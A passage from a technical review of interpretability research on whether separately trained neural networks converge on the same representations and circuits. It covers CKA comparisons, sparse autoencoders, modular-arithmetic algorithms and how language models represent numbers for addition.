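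Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also criticise the evidence from neighbours. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a red sports car may be any other car, while in a set of 15 million it may be the same car from the same angle. As Koepke and colleagues added candidates, the overlap between an image model and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the test becoming stricter. But pairs of text models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same stricter test. Those pairs included OpenLLaMA models with 3 and 13 billion parameters.

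Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that alignment with image models no longer rose with scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The trend partly continued on two older language benchmarks. Image and language models seem to separate broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, in similar ways, but not to share the finer arrangement within each category.

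The part that models share may consist of very few directions. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement on the ordering of distances between images and captions peaked at 0.75 when they kept only each model's three strongest directions, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner compared image models with one another and with brain scans of people looking at pictures. They found that networks of very different designs shared a set of dimensions, and that a network's similarity to the human brain barely fell when they kept only its most widely shared dimensions, fewer than ten in all. Sharing a few dimensions is evidence of convergence, but the models' circuits could still differ a great deal.

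*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that matching patterns don't establish that two models represent the same thing. Without an independent account of what an activation represents, researchers risk mistaking spurious correlations for a shared representation of the world.

### Language models compared with each other

Language models' representations are much more similar to each other than to those of image models. Koepke and colleagues gave detailed captions of photographs to six language models from different families. Within each category of photograph, the models' orderings of distances correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Yamins and Nayebi cite Wolfram and Schein, who found that across several dozen open language models, layers at the same relative depth tend to arrange inputs similarly. For example, a layer halfway through a 24-layer model would tend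 to resemble one halfway through a 48-layer model.

Some of this agreement must come from the inputs, because two captions that share most of their words will produce similar activations in almost any network. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, measured how much similarity exists before training. They compared 14 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, recording activations at the last token of each question. The table gives the average CKA over all 91 pairs of models.

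| What Usama and Chang compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| The same designs with random, untrained weights | 0.864 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 |
| Questions that at most 4 of the 14 models answered correctly | 0.897 |
| Questions that at least 10 answered correctly | 0.830 |

Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, so a high CKA between trained models is not by itself evidence that they learned the same thing. Training may still have created some similarities while removing others. To find out, researchers would need a measure that separates what models learn from what their architecture alone does to the input.

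The "decision" is the first layer at which a simple classifier can predict from the activations whether the model will answer correctly, which isn't necessarily where the model settles on an answer. Usama and Chang interpret the fall from 0.875 to 0.274 to mean that models read questions in similar ways but reason about them differently. They expect findings about early processing, such as induction heads, to carry over between models, but not findings about late reasoning circuits. The name movers in GPT-2 small are near the output, so if they are right, the indirect-object circuit is less likely to carry over.

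The exact boundary may be unreliable. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision, and they don't explain the difference. Late layers prepare a prediction in each model's own token vocabulary, which could lower CKA even if the models reason alike. The average also combines pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size. A decline in similarity towards the output is still plausible. Yamins and Nayebi cite an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, which found that the lower layers of language models were generally more alike across architectures than the higher ones.

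Usama and Chang found that models were slightly more alike on the questions most of them got wrong. This doesn't contradict the contravariance principle, which covers only systems that succeed. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on the easiest problems and 0.76 on the hardest. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, while a common-sense question can be answered correctly in many ways. They offer this explanation after the fact and say it needs independent testing. If it holds, arithmetic circuits should recur more reliably than most.

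They also argue that models share information about whether an answer is correct but don't use it. A classifier trained on one model predicted whether another's answers were correct 66% of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the relevant directions changed 5.5% of answers on the questions that most models got right. Because the models shared so little information, this result is weak evidence that they leave shared information unused.

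### Matching individual neurons and features

A more direct test is to look for the same parts in both models. Wes Gurnee and colleagues did this in 2024 with GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through models of up to about 350 million parameters and correlated the activity of every neuron in one model with that of every neuron in another. They counted a neuron as universal if its highest correlations with neurons in the other models exceeded a chance baseline by at least 0.5. Only 1–5% of neurons qualified, and most of those had a clear role, such as responding to a particular letter, making the next-token prediction more or less certain, or switching off an attention head.

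That share is far below what Yamins and Nayebi's theorem would predict if GPT-2 met the theorem's conditions and needed most of its neurons. Either the task requires only a small share of the neurons, or the models' layers are not close enough to linear copies of each other for the theorem to apply. GPT-2 also uses a smoother activation function than ReLU, but Yamins and Nayebi expect their results to extend to it.

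A low number of matching neurons doesn't mean that the models have different features. If a network spreads each feature over many neurons, two networks could share a feature without sharing a neuron. Researchers try to recover such features with sparse autoencoders, the tool that McCann used to compare Pythia seeds. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of mostly zeros, then tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

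$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and $z_i$ is how active it is on the current token. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature, such as text about baseball or a closing bracket. Newer versions, called TopK autoencoders, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

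Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed in 2025 that the autoencoder itself is a source of disagreement. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 directions on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their directions. The older type of autoencoder, trained with a sparsity penalty, was more consistent than TopK. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful breakdown of activations, but not a definitive list of the features a model uses.

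Any comparison between models has to allow for differences between autoencoders trained on the same model. If autoencoders for two different models shared 20% of their directions, but two autoencoders for one of those models shared only 30%, most of the mismatch between the models would come from the method. A study that trains only one autoencoder per model can't separate the effect of the method from real differences between the models.

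In 2024, Michael Lan and colleagues paired each feature in one model with the feature in another whose activity on the same text was most similar. They then checked whether features with nearby directions in one model were paired with features that also had nearby directions in the other. Their comparisons included Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and two generations of Gemma with about 2 billion parameters. The arrangements were considerably more alike than they would be with random pairings, especially in the middle layers. This is good evidence that models share some structure among their features, since directions weren't used to choose the pairs. It doesn't show how many features have a true counterpart, or that both models use them in the same circuits. Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M are also close in size, so the result is weak evidence about models that differ in size by a factor of a hundred.

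### Convergence only where conditions overlap

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, reject the idea of a single best representation. An animal's Umwelt is the part of the world it can sense and act on. Bees see ultraviolet but not red, because ultraviolet patterns on flowers matter to them. Bosch and colleagues argue that a network has an Umwelt too, which depends on its architecture, training data and objective, and that two systems become alike only to the extent that these overlap. They say a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not have human representations. On this view, the gap between image and language models could persist at any size.

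Both views predict that small and large language models from the same family will be considerably similar, since they share their data, objective and most of their design. Huh and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to small models falling short of the best solution in different ways. Bosch and colleagues treat the differences as systematic, so a small model's representations may be a good solution for a network with limited capacity. Small models could then all resemble each other and still differ from large ones.

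Researchers can test this by comparing small models with each other and with a large one. If small models trained from different seeds disagree about a feature or circuit, there is no single finding to extend. If they agree with each other but not with the large model, the finding is probably specific to their size, and adding more seeds at that size would only make it look more general than it is. There is direct support for extending the finding to the larger size only if the small models agree with each other and with the large one. The Pythia models that Trott used are well suited to this test because they include several seeds at each size.

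## Modular arithmetic in small networks: one algorithm or several

Modular addition is a nearly ideal test of universality because the networks are small enough to analyze completely, researchers can try every possible input, and the mathematics is well understood. If $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$, their sum modulo $p$ is the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $p$. Clocks work modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

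The contravariance principle suggests that a task as simple as modular arithmetic could have many solutions. We would therefore learn more from agreement between networks than from disagreement, which might only mean that the task is too easy to require a single method.

### Adding angles on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with about 226,000 parameters to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon memorised those pairs but kept failing on the rest until around 10,000 passes through the data, when it started to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

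From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, let $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Turn each number into a point on a circle, so that $a$ becomes $(\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a)$.
2. Add the two angles by multiplying coordinates. If the points for $a$ and $b$ are $(x_a, y_a)$ and $(x_b, y_b)$, the trigonometric identities for a sum of angles put the point for $a+b$ at

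$$(x_a x_b - y_a y_b,\ \ y_a x_b + x_a y_b).$$

3. Compare the result with each candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos w_k(a+b-c) = \cos w_k(a+b)\,\cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b)\,\sin w_k c.$$

4. Do this at several frequencies and add up the cosines to get the logit for $c$.

If $c$ is right, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, so the angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. If $c$ is wrong, the cosines mostly differ from one frequency to another.

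Take $p=7$, $a=5$ and $b=4$, where the right answer is 2. With $k=1$, each number is a seventh of a turn further round the circle than the last. The point for 5 is $(-0.223, -0.975)$ and the point for 4 is $(-0.901, -0.434)$. Step 2 gives

$$(-0.223)(-0.901) - (-0.975)(-0.434) \approx -0.22,$$
$$(-0.975)(-0.901) + (-0.223)(-0.434) \approx 0.975,$$

which is the point for 2. The table shows the scores for all seven candidates.

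| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, 2 already ranks first, but it leads 1 and 3 by only 0.38. With two frequencies the lead is 1.60. Adding $k=3$, the only other distinct frequency for $p=7$, would raise it to 3.5.

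The network trained on $p=113$ used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sum of five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five from the logits, the loss rose sharply. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of what the network computed slightly hurt its performance. They found broadly similar results with other prime moduli and numbers of layers.

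### Averaging instead of multiplying

In step 2, the network must multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this, but a network with fixed attention has no obvious way to. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained such networks for $p=59$, giving every position the same attention weight. The networks still learned the task perfectly. Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm they found in these networks the "pizza" and the angle-adding one the "clock".

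A pizza network starts with the same circle, but then averages the two points. The midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in. The midpoint's angle is half the angle needed. The network can double it with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The final comparison with each $c$ is the same as in the clock.

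| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Points on a circle | Points on a circle |
| Combining $a$ and $b$ | Multiply coordinates, which adds the angles | Average the points |
| Where the result lies | On the circle | Inside the circle |
| Operation needed next | None | Absolute value, to double the angle |
| Logit at one frequency | $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$ | $\lvert\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\rvert\,\cos w_k(a+b-c)$ |

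The extra factor in the pizza's logit makes it unreliable for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, whose midpoint is close to the centre. Modulo 7, both $5+4$ and $3+6$ equal 2. At $k=1$ the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, but the pizza gives it 0.90 for $5+4$ and only 0.22 for $3+6$. At $k=2$ the pizza's scores are 0.62 and 0.90, so the second frequency compensates for the low score at the first. As expected, a pizza network reduced to its three main circles was right 91% of the time, while a clock network still scored 100%.

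Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. The first is how similarly the logits respond to small changes in $a$'s embedding and in $b$'s. The responses are generally more similar when a network averages the embeddings than when it multiplies them, because averaging treats the two alike. The similarity was 0.99 in the example pizza network and 0.33 in the example clock network. The second measure, distance irrelevance, is low if the right answer's logit depends mainly on $a-b$. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

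To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with attention set at different points between fixed and fully adjustable. Networks with mostly fixed attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with mostly adjustable attention learned the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the attention had to be closer to fully adjustable before the clock appeared. They think this is because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. A bigger network with the same design could therefore learn a different algorithm from a smaller one.

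Some networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest embedded the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain these networks.

### Shuffles, matrices and cosets

Addition modulo $p$ is one example of a mathematical group, and Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm for all finite groups. It relies on a representation, a rule $\rho$ that assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each candidate $c$ the logit

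$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right),$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is largest when $c=ab$, because the two matrices then cancel to the identity.

For modular addition, the matrix for input $a$ is a rotation through the angle $w_k a$, and the logit for output $c$ becomes $2\cos w_k(a+b-c)$. The clock algorithm is therefore a special case of the representation-based algorithm, and choosing a frequency means choosing a representation.

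Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on each of seven groups, with four seeds per combination. They also trained 50 networks from different seeds on the group $S_5$, the 120 ways to shuffle five objects. These networks most often used two representations, usually the one that records whether a shuffle is even or odd and a particular four-dimensional one. But some used others, and some used more than two. Transformers consistently used fewer representations than MLPs, despite having more parameters. The researchers had expected networks to prefer low-dimensional representations, but found that this was only a tendency.

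Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same design and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, the shuffles of six cards, and found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of a matrix with a single number. Instead, nearly every neuron sorted the shuffles into cosets, equal-sized classes such as "all shuffles that move the first card to fifth place".

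Suppose a neuron has to detect whether two shuffles of five cards, done in a row, move the first card to fifth place. The first shuffle moves that card to position $m$, and the second moves the card in position $m'$ to fifth place. The neuron's weights give each position a different number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. Its input is the number for $m$ minus the number for $m'$, which is zero exactly when the two positions match. With 25 such tests, one for each card and place, a network can identify any of the 120 shuffles.

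Removing the neurons that did not fit this account left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks. Stander and colleagues also replaced each ReLU with an absolute value. If a neuron indicates whether its input is zero, this change should reduce the loss, because ReLU discards the negative half of the signal. The average loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$, which the matrix account does not predict.

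Most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. Chughtai and colleagues had shown that the logits correlate with the trace formula, but Stander and colleagues proved that counting the cosets shared by $ab$ and $c$ gives a similar correlation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later described another structure, called a $\rho$-set circuit. So researchers disagreed about the algorithm used by the same kind of network, even though it had only one hidden layer and they could list every input.

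A poor choice of coordinates can also make one algorithm look like two. Earlier work suggested that networks multiply modulo $p$ less neatly than they add, because their weights contained waves of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the weights look much simpler when the numbers are ordered by their logarithms, meaning their exponents when written as powers of a fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with $6=3^3$ and $4=3^4$. Multiplying 6 by 4 adds the exponents to give $3^7$, which equals $3^1=3$ because the powers repeat every six steps. A one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 used only a few frequencies to add such exponents, much as the clock adds numbers.

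### The case for a single algorithm

Two papers from 2025 argue that networks appear to solve modular addition in different ways only because the networks are described in too much detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because each remainder rules out most candidates and only 10 fits both.

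This is exact only if the modulus has suitable factors, and a prime has none. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, in which each frequency gives higher scores to a group of candidates that are close together on its circle. In the example for $p=7$, the candidates with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3 at $k=1$ and 2, 5 and 6 at $k=2$, so only 2 is in both groups.

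Their theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks $m$ frequencies at random for a modulus $n$, then with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer leads every other by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $n=113$, a 90% probability and a lead of 10%, the bound is 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. Making $n$ ten times larger requires only about two more.

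McCracken and colleagues tested this on MLPs and on both clock and pizza transformers, with one to four layers. The number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of $n$. In the first layer of every architecture, a neuron's input was close to the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ with the same frequency. In most training settings, replacing the neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy, although later layers of transformers also needed waves in $a+b$. With $n=66$, which is not prime, networks more often used frequencies to which the exact theorem applies.

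This is good evidence that the networks share something. But "combine several periodic tests and pick the answer that passes them all" is a loose description, which McCracken and colleagues intend to be general enough to cover both clock and pizza networks. We can't use it to predict which pairs of numbers a damaged network will get wrong.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that even at a finer level, clock and pizza networks are not a counterexample to universality. They compared four designs for $n=59$. Two were transformers, one with fixed attention, which supposedly learns the pizza algorithm, and one with adjustable attention, which supposedly learns the clock. The other two were MLPs, one that receives the sum of the two embeddings and one that receives them side by side.

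They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the shape that all 3,481 input pairs form in the neurons' inputs. If attention had already added the angles, as the clock requires, the shape would be a circle. Instead, it was a filled disc in both transformers and in the MLP that receives a sum, and two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. Even a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published showed the same result. The MLP with side-by-side inputs formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needed four directions.

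Neurons whose two waves are aligned respond most strongly when $a=b$, and a group of them forms a disc. If the two waves shift independently, the group forms a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded where each neuron peaked across hundreds of training runs, then measured how different the resulting distributions were, with 0 meaning identical. The two kinds of transformer differed by about 0.02–0.03, and the side-by-side MLP differed from the other designs by 0.17–0.29. They also counted holes in the shapes at each layer of networks with up to three layers, using 100 seeds for each, and found nearly identical counts for the two kinds of transformer at every depth.

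Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' results make it hard to argue that clock and pizza are separate algorithms and that each network learns one or the other. But on Zhong and colleagues' first measure, which compares the responses to $a$ and $b$, the two kinds of transformer still differed by 0.78. Some neurons in the networks with adjustable attention also carried a wave in $a+b$, which the clock's multiplication would produce. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat this wave as a weak side effect of attention. Most of these transformers probably use the pizza algorithm with a varying amount of the clock mixed in, the kind of hybrid that Zhong and colleagues had already suggested might exist.

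The torus is a bigger problem for a strong version of universality. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count it as the same solution because flattening a torus in the right way gives the disc. But a torus network responds about equally to all pairs of numbers, so it doesn't share the pizza's weakness on pairs from opposite sides of the circle. Removing frequencies should therefore cause different mistakes in the two designs.

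### Which frequencies a network learns

Even two networks with the same design usually learn different frequencies. If $p$ is prime, the task favours no frequency over another, because multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant turns one frequency into another and leaves the addition table correct. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a wide enough ReLU network can add modulo an odd prime using any chosen non-zero frequencies. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies from 56, so a second network is very unlikely to learn the same five by chance.

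The starting weights seem to determine which frequencies a network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified two-layer network that frequencies compete within each neuron. The winner is the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights. In principle, one could therefore predict a network's frequencies from its seed, but not from another network's frequencies.

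He and colleagues also show how this kind of variation can disappear. Their trained network had 512 neurons for $p=23$, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same even coverage in other two-layer networks trained on every input pair. Two networks that both learn every available frequency will have the same set. However, McCracken and colleagues found that networks learn only a handful of frequencies when they have a second hidden layer or learn their own embeddings, though they don't know why.

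The number of neurons in the circuit varies too. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained MLPs with two hidden layers to add modulo 31 and changed only the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into weight updates. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same circular algorithm, not the pizza algorithm. That fits the results on shape, since these MLPs receive their inputs side by side. Standard training concentrated the computation in the equivalent of 154 of the first layer's 256 neurons, while a rule that gave every neuron an equally strong learning signal spread it over 254. Networks with spread-out circuits withstood the loss of neurons better, and those with concentrated circuits learned subtraction about twice as fast.

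Whether modular addition supports universality therefore depends on the level of description:

| Level | Do separately trained networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Algorithm, loosely described | Mostly, apart from the networks without circular embeddings |
| How the network combines $a$ and $b$ | Only if the designs are similar |
| Frequencies | Rarely, unless the networks learn all of them |
| Number of neurons that do the work | Only under similar learning rules and widths |

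Which frequencies a network learns is arbitrary partly because the frequencies are interchangeable. The representations of $S_5$ are not interchangeable, and networks trained on that group learned some clearly more often than others, although the choice still varied with the seed. A language task is unlikely to have the perfect symmetry of addition modulo a prime, so its circuits may vary less from seed to seed than these frequencies do.

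When Sager and colleagues widened the first layer from 256 neurons to 2,048 under standard training, the effective size of the circuit rose only from 154 to 332, so its share of the layer fell from 60% to 16%. Someone who knew the small network could have predicted the large one's algorithm, but would have badly overestimated how many of its neurons were part of the circuit.

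## How language models represent numbers, and whether the toy circuit reappears

Small networks that learn modular addition settle on their frequencies almost at random, because no frequency suits the task better than another. In ordinary text, people write numbers in base 10, which favours some frequencies. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added, so ordinary addition contains addition modulo 10. A language model could therefore use the toy network's method to get the last digit of 36 + 59, even though the full sum doesn't wrap round.

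The clock algorithm would reappear in full only if a model placed numbers on circles, added their angles and compared the result with each possible answer. There is good evidence that models of many sizes place numbers on circles, but much less that they add the angles.

### Waves in the logits

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to add numbers up to 260. The model got 99.7% of new sums right. When they converted the residual stream to logits partway through the network, the highest-scoring answer was often wrong but within 10 of the right one.

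They then split each layer's contribution to the logits into waves, as a Fourier transform does for sound. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2 favours all even answers or all odd ones, and a wave of period 10 favours answers with a particular last digit. Long waves favour answers of roughly the right size. The table shows the model's accuracy after Zhou and colleagues removed one kind of wave.

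| Outputs they filtered | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fit this division of labour. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6.

Pretraining on text supplied the periodic features. GPT-2 XL trained from scratch on only the sums had no such features. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% with all five random seeds when Zhou and colleagues gave it pretrained token embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer.

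The filtering experiments used a model fine-tuned for addition, and the evidence for models without fine-tuning is less direct. When prompted with four worked examples, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) had waves with similar periods. Multiples of 10 made up 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's.

### From a circle to a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning. On sums of two numbers below 100, the models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the activation for a number $a$ as a line combined with four circles:

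$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix. A line and one circle together make a helix, so they call this shape a generalised helix.

To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number with the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activation and 6.1 for a version that kept only the nine directions of greatest variance. GPT-J therefore uses most of what the helix describes. The helix did worse than those nine directions on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it isn't a complete account of how the model represents numbers.

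Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and later MLPs convert it into an answer.

However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs turn the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for $a+b$. The clock and pizza algorithms differ at that step, so calling the models' algorithm a clock goes beyond the evidence. The helix for $a+b$ also mattered less in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they suspect that Llama uses additional methods.

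### One algorithm or many small rules?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, and reached a different conclusion. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they found a circuit for basic arithmetic with a faithfulness of 0.96. In its later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

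Each of these neurons seemed to follow a simple rule. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to an even first number or to a particular remainder. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each slightly raise the logit of the answer, 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a type of rule and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on the problems that the rule covered, and by less on other problems.

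Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, followed the influence of one feature on another, and checked the results by changing features in the original model. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One adds "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other uses the stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

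The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the publication year is 1959 plus the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence of what the feature does. But they say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so Haiku may well have other ways to add.

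These accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. Both GPT-2 XL and Haiku estimate the size of the answer separately from its last digit. A neuron that responds to even results is half of a wave with period 2, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be part of a much longer wave. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, and describes them as compatible with the heuristics.

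In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show how the same neurons could fit both descriptions. They found 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP of Llama-3.1-8B that are central to addition. Ablating these neurons reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

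On questions about the time of day, one neuron with period 5 combines a signal for a starting hour that is a multiple of five with a signal for an added number of hours that leaves remainder 1 when divided by five. This neuron looks like a heuristic on its own, but each neuron in the group also writes a vector in the plane of the period-5 circle. These vectors add up to one that points to the remainder of the starting hour plus the added hours. At least in this layer, the disagreement seems to be largely about whether to describe the neurons individually or together.

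### A pattern that needs no model

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how widespread the periodic features are and what causes them. Four of its five authors had worked on the GPT-2 XL study. The paper measures how strongly the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 vary at each period. A spike at period 10 indicates a pattern that repeats every ten numbers.

Fu and colleagues found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and models with other designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM. The spikes also appeared in GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word a fixed vector based on the words around it. They even appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers, such as 50 and 200, more often than their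 neighbours.

Stayton recommends a null model for claims of convergence in biology, and the counts can serve as one here. If a table of frequencies has the same spikes as a language model, the spikes are not evidence that the model has learned anything about arithmetic.

Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of convergence. Spectral convergence means the models share the spikes. Geometric convergence means that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings, can identify a number's remainder, which for period 10 is its last digit.

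### Why a spike isn't enough

The link between the spike and the probe works as follows for period 10:

1. Sort the numbers from 0 to 999 into ten groups by last digit, and average the embeddings in each group.
2. The power at period 10 and its harmonics (shorter waves that also repeat every ten numbers) equals 1,000 times the variance among these ten averages.
3. If this power is zero, the averages are identical and the probe has no difference between them to learn from. The probe therefore needs some power at period 10.
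4. The power does not depend on how far individual numbers lie from their group's average. If the groups are widely scattered, they overlap and the probe fails.

Fu and colleagues prove the last point by giving each number $n$ a one-dimensional embedding:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor,$$

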